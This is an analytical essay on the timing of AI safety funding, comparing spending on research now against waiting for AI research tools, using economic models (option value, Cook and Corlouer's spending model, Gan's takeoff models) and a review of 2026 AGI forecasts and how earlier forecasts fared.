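If *D* is 0.6, an officer who spends 0.6 now succeeds whether or not the tools arrive in time, whereas one who holds the whole budget succeeds only 70% of the time. If *D* is 5, present work alone can't succeed, because the whole budget buys only 1 unit today. The officer then needs the later tools to arrive in time and must have held enough money to use them, which is at least 0.44 of the budget when *m* = 10. Holding that much gives a 70% chance of success, and spending money now does not raise that chance.

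A hedge can even do harm. If *D* is 9, the officer has to hold at least 0.89 of the budget. Spending a third now, as in Case 2, would leave a total of 7 units in the good world and far too little in the bad one, so the project would fail in both. The value of a hedge therefore depends on how difficult alignment is.

Nobody knows that difficulty even roughly. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a chart of the possibilities, running from trivial through steam engines, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives person-year figures for some of these levels, again using rough estimates from AI models. By these estimates, making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million.

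Suppose one unit of budget is 10,000 person-years, about as much as the field has done already. If alignment is as hard as steam-engine safety, it needs another 0.5 to 2 units, so present work might just be enough. If it is as hard as Apollo, it needs about 350 more units, and even tools with a multiplier of 10 would fall far short. The post's own guess, that the field is 10% to 20% of the way there, lies between the two. Taken literally, it leaves 4 to 9 units of work, which the later tools could finish but present work alone could not.

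These figures deserve little weight on their own, and effort is a poor measure of some kinds of difficulty. The same post estimates that P versus NP might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, roughly as many as steam-engine safety, but few people can supply the ideas it needs. There is better support for a wide range of possible difficulty for alignment. Evan Hubinger (2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment is very possibly as hard as Apollo, and that researchers have not seen much evidence to rule this out.

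When the planner doesn't know where the threshold is, the expected returns are logarithmic, as in Case 2. Cotton-Barratt showed this in 2014 for problems that people have to solve only once and whose difficulty is so uncertain that no tenfold range should hold more than about 30% of the probability. For such a problem, a reasonable approximation is to spread the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that the difficulty is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 units as between 10 and 100. Each doubling of resources then adds the same chance of success, even though the actual threshold is sharp. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

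This gives the officer a reason to use a logarithm in a bet that happens only once. The reason holds only where the probability is evenly spread, and it can't stay evenly spread for ever. If the even spread covers four factors of ten, and *q* and *m* are still 0.7 and 10, the chances of success are as follows.

| Possible difficulty, in units | Hold everything | Spend a third now | Spend everything now |
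|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 10 | 70% | 86% | 75% |
| 0.01 to 100 | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 18% | 15% | 0% |

If alignment may turn out to be easy, spending a third of the budget now raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points over holding all of it, and even spending the whole budget now beats holding it. In the middle row, spending a third now still adds 8 points. If alignment certainly needs more than one unit, spending a third now lowers the chance of success, because present work can't be enough and the money would go further later.

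So pessimists about the difficulty of alignment have less reason than optimists to hedge with direct research, even though pessimists are usually the people who most want work to start early. Their better arguments for starting early are that the work takes a long time and has to be done in sequence, which this model doesn't include, or that early work makes the later tools more useful.

The logarithm can also fail when part of the job is predictable. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines an unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work, so any effort below 1,000 units has no chance of success. Alignment may well have a routine part too, such as testing each new system before a company releases it. A small early budget can't complete that part, although it might help to design the tests.

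### Case 4: groundwork

In the cases so far, research done now and research done later simply add up. But some present work makes the later tools more productive. Let the multiplier rise from *m* to *m*(1 + *kx*), where *k* measures how much groundwork helps. With *k* = 3, for example, spending a third of the budget on groundwork doubles the output of the later tools. If value is again proportional to research, the officer maximises:

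*x* + *qm*(1 + *kx*)(1 − *x*)

The derivative is 1 + *qm*(*k* − 1 − 2*kx*), and setting it to zero gives:

best *x* = (*k* − 1 + 1/(*qm*))/(2*k*)

With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, the best share to spend on groundwork is 0.07 when *k* is 1 and 0.36 when *k* is 3. Expected research rises from 7 units to 7.04 at *k* = 1, which is hardly worthwhile, and to 9.7 at *k* = 3. Below about *k* = 0.86, the officer should do no groundwork, because the money does more good if held for the tools.

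In Case 1, with the same proportional value and the same *q* and *m*, the officer held everything. Here the officer may spend a third now, only because the later tools will be so productive. The share spent now hardly depends on *q*. At *k* = 3 and *m* = 10, it is 0.39 if *q* is 0.3 and 0.35 if the tools are certain to arrive in time. As long as *k* is high, someone confident of a long window has nearly as much reason as anyone else to do groundwork, even with almost no reason to hedge.

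*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) distinguishes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and AI will do so much more of it than people that present research is somewhat marginal. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they direct the AIs and judge their results. What people learn today could then be worth ten times as much during the last stretch before dangerous AI. Gietelink Oldenziel calls both models highly simplified.

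Case 4 lies between the two. The 1 in (1 + *kx*) represents what the tools can do without groundwork, which matters less as *k* grows. In a purely multiplicative model, where the tools produce nothing unless someone has prepared for them, the best share to spend now would approach one half.

Much therefore depends on *k*, which nobody has measured and which must differ between kinds of work. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post compared two ways a researcher could prepare for AIs that will work on some problem X. The researcher could study X now in order to supervise those AIs later, or could work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people monitor and check AIs more capable than themselves. The reader expected oversight work to help more, even with X, because a shortage of good supervisors would not last long, while poor oversight could stop people from using the stronger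 AIs at all. Better oversight would also help with other problems.

A sceptic objected that this assumes people can tell when a stronger model is as safe to use as a weaker one. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to 99%, and the sceptic thought that only basic research on alignment could narrow that range. The first reader replied that estimates for a particular model in a particular use would differ much less, and that a company could ask its safety team whether two plans worried them equally. This rule is workable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the team could be equally unworried by both plans and wrong about both.

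Another commenter said that language models multiply a user's competence, and found them useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already. On other questions, it was too hard to pick out the correct answer from the convincing wrong ones that tended to come first. If that is still true of stronger models, understanding a problem raises *k* for that problem, so the slow personal study that the first reader wanted to skip has some value.

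Unfinished groundwork can still be useful. A comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that a future AI could use even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. On this view, a theoretical programme that would take people decades can be worth starting two years before the tools arrive. In Case 3 the same programme would be worthless, because it would not reach its threshold in time.

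### The value of keeping the choice open

The calculation so far assumes that the officer decides once and learns nothing afterwards. In practice, the officer will see better forecasts and better tools before 2028, and can take them into account when spending any money still in the bank. Economists call the value of being able to choose later "option value".

Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) gives a simple example. A project will pay $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next period the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal chances. Starting today earns 20 cents. Waiting, and starting only if the cost falls, earns $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average, so waiting is better even though the project is already worth doing.

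Pindyck's project will still be available next period. If danger could make it worthless before then, waiting would be worth 60 cents times *q*, the chance that the project keeps its value. That would beat the 20 cents from starting today only if *q* were above one third. The chance to learn makes the officer more willing to wait, but the window for useful work still has to be long enough.

The same idea applies to Case 2. Suppose that when danger is going to come first, the officer has a 50% chance of getting a warning early enough to spend the held money at today's rate. With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, the best share to spend at the start then falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If a timely warning were certain, the officer could hold everything. But if the warning comes three months before danger, when every competent researcher already has a job, the held money may buy very little. A research lead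 who disbands a team in 2026 is even worse off, because reassembling it could take longer than the warning allows.

Some knowledge comes only from doing the work. Pindyck calls this technical uncertainty, and it favors starting over waiting. Suppose the first stage of a project costs $1, there is a 50% chance that it will also need a second stage costing $4, and the finished project pays $2.80. Committing to finish it would cost $3 on average, for an average loss of 20 cents. But an investor who pays for the first stage and gives up if the second proves necessary makes 40 cents on average. Waiting wouldn't reveal whether the second stage is needed, because the investor can learn that only by doing the first.

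Both kinds of uncertainty affect the officer. The future price of research depends on the progress of AI, which the officer can watch for free, and that favours waiting. The difficulty of detecting concealed aims is at least partly technical, so someone has to attempt the work to find out how hard it is. A small first study can therefore be worth funding even if the full project isn't. If the study shows that the present approach is hopeless, the officer can keep the rest of the money for better tools or move it to another problem.

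The two also differ in what can't be undone. Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict, in which the cost of a policy can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but the damage from pollution may be irreversible. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* explains that the first favours acting later and the second favours acting earlier. Similarly, the officer can't recover a grant spent on a study that AI could have done in an afternoon, or a year in which nobody looked for a problem. The lost year is a much larger loss if the problem leads to a catastrophe, but it is much less likely to matter if others are already looking.

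Arguments for slowing AI down also rely on option value, but they don't apply to slowing safety research. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), society learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Slowing development now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Delaying a safety grant doesn't preserve that option, because companies keep developing AI in the meantime.

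### What the model leaves out

Averaging *q* and *m* separately can give the wrong answer even in Case 1. Suppose that slow and fast takeoff are equally likely. In a slow takeoff, the tools double research output and have a 90% chance of arriving in time. In a fast takeoff, they multiply it by fifty but always arrive too late. Held money would yield 1.8 units for each unit of budget in a slow takeoff and nothing in a fast one. The average is 0.9, so the officer should spend now. Multiplying the average *q* of 0.45 by the average *m* of 26 gives 11.7, which would wrongly make the case for holding the money look overwhelming. Anyone using the formulas should work out *qm* separately for each kind of takeoff and then average the results.

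The model also assumes that the window is either long enough for all the deferred work or too short for any of it. A real project may be only half finished when the window closes, which still gives useful results if it is a batch of separate experiments but not if it is a proof. The model accounts for serial time only implicitly, through *q*. It also counts every unit of later research as sound, although people may not be able to check it.

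Another assumption is that all the danger arrives at one moment. If the risk instead builds up month by month, early research protects people throughout, while later research can't undo an earlier catastrophe. The economist Li Gan models this kind of risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which follows a leading AI company through an 18-month takeoff, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. Each month brings some chance of an irreversible loss of control, and safety research lowers that chance for every later AI model. If the company proceeds at full speed, the total probability of catastrophe is 75%. This figure and the model's other settings draw on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on measurements.

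In Gan's model, the benefit of a month's pause for safety research is the knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead. The downside is the danger of keeping the current AI model in use for another month. At the start, the benefit is about fifty times the downside, because the current AI model is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. If safety research continues at its usual rate during the pause, an extra month stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the takeoff. By then, the current AI model is itself dangerous and there is little left that new knowledge could help protect.

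Gan then asks when a company that can pause only once, for 12 months, should do so. A later pause is better only if the extra protection it gives afterwards outweighs the protection lost in the meantime plus any added danger during the pause. Pausing immediately and moving the computing power for capability research to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. In Case 1, by contrast, a multiplier of 3 would justify waiting whenever *q* was above one third.

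Early knowledge can also go out of date, which is a reason to wait that the two-period model leaves out. If half of what a company learns at the start no longer applies by the end, but research doesn't become more productive, the best time to start the pause moves only to the third month, and the gain is negligible. If research also becomes more productive, the best time is about nine months in, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

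## What do published models of spending over time recommend?

A real foundation, unlike the officer in the two-period model, can spend something every year and change its plan as it learns more. Several researchers have worked out how to spread AI safety spending over time, mostly before AI could do much of the research itself. One of the early models includes a period of last-minute spending that comes close to putting a value on better research tools, though none was designed to do so.

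### Why an uncertain date favours early work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) added a reason for working early that, unlike Ord's, depends on uncertainty about when AI will become dangerous. If the danger comes soon, only people already working on the problem can have helped, whereas if it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute, probably in growing numbers each year. With diminishing returns, a year of work does more good when the total amount of work is small. Present work should therefore give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify.

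The report compares work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within twenty years of 2015, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", in the fifty years after that. Returns are again logarithmic, so an extra unit of work adds a chance of success proportional to one divided by the total effort. The value of work on the soon scenario, relative to work on the later one, is then:

*p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *n*(soon)/*n*(later) × *r*(later)/*r*(soon)

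Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant present work is likely to be, and *r* is the total effort people will have put in by the time they need a solution. By the median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, and the later scenario would receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less likely.

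This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever has already gone into it. Adding 1% to the total today then adds 1% to the total at every later date. The ratio of work already done, with a median estimate of 3, therefore replaces the ratio of total efforts. The product falls to 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two assumptions.

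The estimates behind the medians also vary widely. In the first calculation, the product ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to about 150 with all the highest. Perhaps nobody held either extreme set of views, but the report acknowledges that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the answer. It concludes only that the field may be neglecting early scenarios. One possible reason for this neglect is fear of embarrassment, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will usually look foolish afterwards, even if the preparation was sensible.

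The foundation officer can use the same formula to compare a scenario in which danger arrives before the research tools with one in which it arrives after them. If *q* is 0.7, the first scenario is 0.43 times as likely as the second. Suppose the tools mean that ten times as much research exists by the time it is needed. Present research that helps only if the tools come too late is then worth 4.3 times as much as equally relevant research that helps only if they come in time. The officer should therefore fund work now that would be useful if the tools came too late, such as tests for models much like today's.

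When the total amount of safety research is small, each unit is more valuable but no easier to buy. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AI takes over AI research soon, safety funders probably won't have managed to spend most of their money well by then. They would also have little time to use AI labour under human control before superintelligence arrived.

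### A model of money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a much more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the companies developing AI, and invests the rest. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, whenever it arrives.

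The model follows three stocks: money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*). If *x* is yearly spending on research and *y* is yearly spending on influence, then with the authors' main guesses the stocks change as follows:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *y*^0.2 · *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research goes out of date at about 3% a year, while influence fades much faster, with a half-life of less than three years. Having influence already makes it easier to gain more. But *c* falls over time as other groups compete for the developers' attention, so each dollar buys less influence than it did. (The general version also lets existing research make new research cheaper or dearer. The authors weren't sure which effect was stronger and left both out.)

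The exponent 0.3 matters most for deferral. At that value, doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. A funder who saves four years' budget and spends it all in one year gets less than 40% as much research as one who spreads it evenly over the four years. The model doesn't explicitly include serial time, but this penalty for hurrying has some of the same effect.

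Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (*gR*^ρ + (1 − *g*)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight *g* sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very low values the scarcer one limits what the two can achieve together. The model uses ρ = 0.3, which reflects the view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

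If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*0)))

A little preparation achieves almost nothing when the funder is far from ready. The same amount achieves most near *S*0, where the chance of success is one half, and then less again as success becomes likely. The steepness *l* and the midpoint *S*0 express how hard the problem is. Finally, the model averages over arrival dates:

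*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) represents the funder's timelines, and *d* is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest *U*, though it doesn't always find the best one.

The inputs are 2022 guesses by Cook, who reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". They are also out of date. The starting sum of $4 billion came from an estimate of the effective altruism community's wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. The comparisons between cases are still worth reading, but the exact percentages are not a guide for a funder in late 2026.

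### How fast the model says to spend

The table gives the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer recommend spending each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are how much better the recommended schedule does than spending 4% a year forever, a higher rate than they thought funders were spending. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

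| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

The spending rates are approximate, and the authors give slightly different rates in different places for the hard cases. The gains are relative. In the run they used to compare budgets, the discounted chance of success was about 32%, so a 15% gain would be worth about four percentage points. The best schedule usually gains 5% to 15% over the simpler rule of spending only what the investments earn.

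Shorter timelines favour faster spending at every level of difficulty, but greater difficulty favours saving when timelines are long and faster spending when they are short. If AGI is probably decades away, small sums spent on a hard problem achieve little at the bottom of the S-curve, while saved money may grow enough to reach the steep part later. This resembles the threshold case in the two-period model, where pessimists had less reason to hedge. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, there is no time for the money to grow, so the funder does best by spending quickly to reach the steep part.

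The recommended rates are less extreme when the inputs are uncertain too. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for spending rules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year, close to the earlier 4% benchmark. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These results are rough because the runs used few samples.

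### Last-minute spending

The part of the model most relevant to deferral is the "fire alarm", a signal that AGI is exactly six months or a year away. There are no false alarms. When it sounds, the funder can spend some of the remaining money on last-minute research and influence. The authors assumed that the funder could spend only 10% of the remaining money in six months or 20% in a year, because some of it would be hard to turn into cash, payments take time, and the funder might not fully believe the alarm.

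A six-month alarm raised the model's measure of success by 36% and a one-year alarm by 56%. The alarm also raised the recommended spending before it sounded, which is surprising at first because a chance to spend money later seems like a reason to save it.

One likely reason is that the chance of success follows an S-curve. Suppose the last-minute work raises that chance from 10% to 30%. The curve is 2.3 times as steep at 30%, so each unit of research done beforehand is worth more than it would be without the alarm. A larger starting fund has the same effect in the model, because a funder with more money spends immediately to reach the steep part of the curve instead of saving as a poorer funder would.

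With these inputs, the funder also gains little by saving money for the alarm. Cook and Corlouer expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people able to help, so they cut the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 after the alarm. Doubling spending then raises the rate of last-minute research by only 3.5%. Doubling the research done beforehand raises it by 23%, because they assumed that the few people still able to make progress would build on earlier work. The model's support for early research as groundwork for the final months therefore depends on the inputs they chose.

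Part of the gain may come from extra time. In the equations, AGI arrives at date *t* if there is no alarm, but if there is one, the alarm sounds at date *t* and AGI arrives six months or a year later. The funder with an alarm therefore has more time to work, unless the user moves the dates earlier to compensate.

More seriously, a reader found that the value of last-minute spending depends on the units of money, because the exponent changes halfway through. Under the model's equations, counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars makes last-minute research about nine times less important relative to existing research. The reply was that the main results assume no alarm, so the error does not affect them. That is fair, but the error leaves little reason to trust the figures of 36% and 56%.

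The paper considers a choice like the foundation officer's. It suggests that anyone expecting a slow takeoff, with time to use highly capable AI tools, could model it as an alarm period with high returns to research. Nobody appears to have published a run with that assumption. The main alarm results assume that returns are much lower during the alarm than before it, and the runs with random inputs assume that they are the same. In the runs with random inputs, Cook expected the alarm to lower early spending, not raise it. This suggests that the surprising result depends on last-minute research being so unproductive.

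The proposed fix for the units problem was to keep the exponent at 0.3 and multiply the returns during the alarm by a constant, which would be the research multiplier, *m*. Suppose the funder has $4 billion, spends $400 million a year on research and nothing on influence, and knows that an alarm is coming. A rough calculation, ignoring interest and the effect of earlier research on later research, gives the values of *m* at which saving one more dollar beats spending it now. If the alarm lasts six months and the funder can spend 10% of its money during it, *m* must be above about 16. If the alarm lasts a year and the funder can spend 20%, *m* must be above about 8. Even if the funder could spend everything during that year, *m* would have to be above 5.

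By contrast, in the simplest case of the two-period model, a funder certain that the tools would arrive in time should hold money whenever *m* is above 1. The difference arises because the funder can't spend some of the money before AGI arrives and gets lower returns on money spent in a hurry. An officer who plans to wait for better tools therefore needs to know how quickly a saved grant can become useful research. Signing agreements now with research groups and suppliers of computing power could make a larger share of the money usable later.

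### Better forecasts and an earlier model

If the right schedule depends so much on timelines, better forecasts should help funders. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much, using two forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who goes from near certainty in the forecast with the 2039 median to near certainty in the one with the 2027 median, and changes the schedule to match, gains about 40%. A funder who makes the opposite change gains about 20%.

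A funder gains almost nothing when its confidence in one of the forecasts shifts by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moves from 40% to 60%. A foundation that already gives both forecasts serious weight should therefore not expect much from refining those probabilities. Cook also thought funders were spending too slowly under either forecast, so they could start spending faster without settling which was right.

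An earlier model by Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also recommends faster spending when timelines are shorter, but at much lower rates. If the median estimate for AI's arrival is around 2050, recommended spending peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the model recommends spending 5% of capital a year for the first decade, and if it is a century away, nothing for the first fifty years.

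Two assumptions help keep these rates low. In Dickens's model, the funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so waiting carries no penalty. The funder also values whatever money is left after AGI arrives safely. In an earlier draft without this second assumption, the funder spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything. A foundation that cares only about getting through the arrival of dangerous AI should therefore not treat 5% as a ceiling.

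In reply to a reader, Dickens also adapted the model from money to researchers, who can either do safety research or recruit and train others. In this version, if the field had 1% of the labour it needed, capacity grew by 20% a year and the median arrival date was 2050, everyone should build capacity until 2050 and only then start direct research. This extreme recommendation again assumes that a large group of researchers can get results immediately.

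### What the models hold fixed

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it leaves out other people's research. A university or an AI company might solve part of the problem whatever the funder does. They argue that if there is little outside research, leaving it out makes no difference, and if there is a great deal, the funder's schedule doesn't matter. This argument doesn't cover the cases in between. In the two-period model, for example, a small funder who expected AI companies to do plenty of research late but little early had good reason to spend early.

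In the model, the funder also can't change when AGI arrives, even by spending on influence. The authors doubt that funders could delay AGI by much, particularly if it is coming soon, but accept that this is less convincing if it is far off. The model doesn't let AI progress speed up safety research directly either, so they suggested using the fire alarm to represent that effect.

The model has around forty inputs, and the paper's defense is that users can switch many of them off and enter their own values for the rest. The random-input runs are a better defense because they show which advice holds when most of the inputs are wrong. The advice to spend somewhat faster than funders did in 2022 still holds in those runs, but the advice to spend 30% a year does not.

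Another objection is that much faster spending might waste money or do harm. One reader suspected that good projects would run out, or that the field would get a reputation for extravagance. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. Its authors acknowledge that funders in 2022 were short of good projects and of people to vet them. They expected both shortages to ease, which would make later spending more productive than it is in the model.

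The reader who found the units problem also objected to the assumption of a single funder. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory. For example, if the officer and a larger foundation each save because they expect the other to spend now, neither funds the early work. The reply was that funders worried about AI catastrophe want the same thing, and that their spending probably doesn't change what AI companies do. The first claim is plausible for a few foundations that talk to one another. The second is harder to rely on if companies will do most of the later safety research, since they might do less of it when outsiders do more.

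### Models that include AI research labour

The closest recent models describe AI companies rather than foundations. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks when a company should give computing power to safety research during the 18-month takeoff from Gan's model of pauses. The company divides a growing supply of chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Gan represents AI labour as computing power, and better AI systems make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff.

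If a regulator limits how much service customers can lose, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to a constant 15% or so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of service, a schedule that starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls back to 5% by about the fifteenth month cuts it to 51%. Early safety research protects more of the takeoff, as in the model of pauses, and takes less service from customers because the models they give up are still weaker.

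Better tools can reverse this advice only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive during the takeoff. The full condition is stricter. For the scenario's full-speed path, Gan's formula requires safety research to become roughly sixteen times as productive before the company should shift computing power from customers to safety later on. The baseline assumes no increase in safety productivity, even though AI makes capability research ten times as fast. On this calculation, a tenfold increase would leave the advice unchanged, even though anyone who expects AI to help both kinds of research equally would reject the baseline assumption.

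Gan's model of pauses also gives a minimum time for late safety work. To keep the final AI model's risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month, the company has to learn enough to cut that AI model's danger by a factor of 57. At Gan's estimate of research productivity, this takes at least 17 months with every chip working on safety. If safety research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months that Gan's model allows (an 18-month takeoff plus a year of delay).

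Both of these models begin when AI has already automated software engineering, so a foundation can't use them to work out how much to spend before then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) includes progress in safety, but it is about when to develop superintelligence, not when to fund research. Nobody appears to have published a model that combines a funder's spending before the takeoff with AI research labour during it.

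Gan's figures suggest that such a model might count the head start that earlier research would give the company, since safety knowledge starts at zero when the takeoff begins. Research that halved the danger of every later model would save the company almost three months of using all its computing power for safety work. The officer's small team is unlikely to achieve that alone, but even a tenth of that head start would save more than a week.

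## How much does the answer depend on when dangerous AI arrives?

If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, a programme that takes people five years will not finish in time, although AI might still be able to use an incomplete agenda. This makes quick projects more attractive. But AI research tools would probably arrive soon too, so the foundation officer would not have to wait long to use any effort saved for them.

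If AI becomes dangerous in 2045, slow work has time to mature. A funder could start a new field and see its first students lead research groups. But today's specific findings would have longer to go out of date. If research loses 3% of its value a year, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, work from 2026 would have 94% of its value left in 2028 and 56% in 2045. A finding about how one company's 2026 model conceals its aims would surely lose value much faster. The tools needed for deferred work could also be many years away, and nobody would benefit from that work in the meantime.

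### What forecasters expect

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they concern different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts the arrival of "minimal AGI", which could do the mental tasks that most people typically do. He earlier estimated a 50% chance of it by 2028, with full AGI following three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By late November 2026 his provisional estimate was 65% before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

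Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis had narrowed an earlier forecast to two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project differ mainly on whether AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power is fixed. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this will produce an explosion in abilities within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Patel's own view, explained in *Responding to objections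 to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), is closer to Kokotajlo's.

The latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the panel's forecast with the "AGI 2027" prediction in this year's *State of AI Report*. That prediction has no definition, so it will be hard to score.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
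|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
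| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP, April to May 2026 | AI outdoes the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

None of these events is the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and an AI could be dangerous well before it met LEAP's cost limit. Christiano comes closer to forecasting danger. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looks more like 10% than 1%, and he puts it significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions.

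### How recent forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate predictions.

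The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

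Cotra had a similar experience with software. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

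Some forecasts expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described a takeoff during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

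This record is a reason to move slow forecasts earlier, but the misses are not independent. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd attributes many of the misses to that one question. The faster progress did last, so people who expected a return to the old trend were wrong about several measures at once. They were also predicting test scores and revenue, and someone could predict either well without knowing which score makes an AI dangerous.

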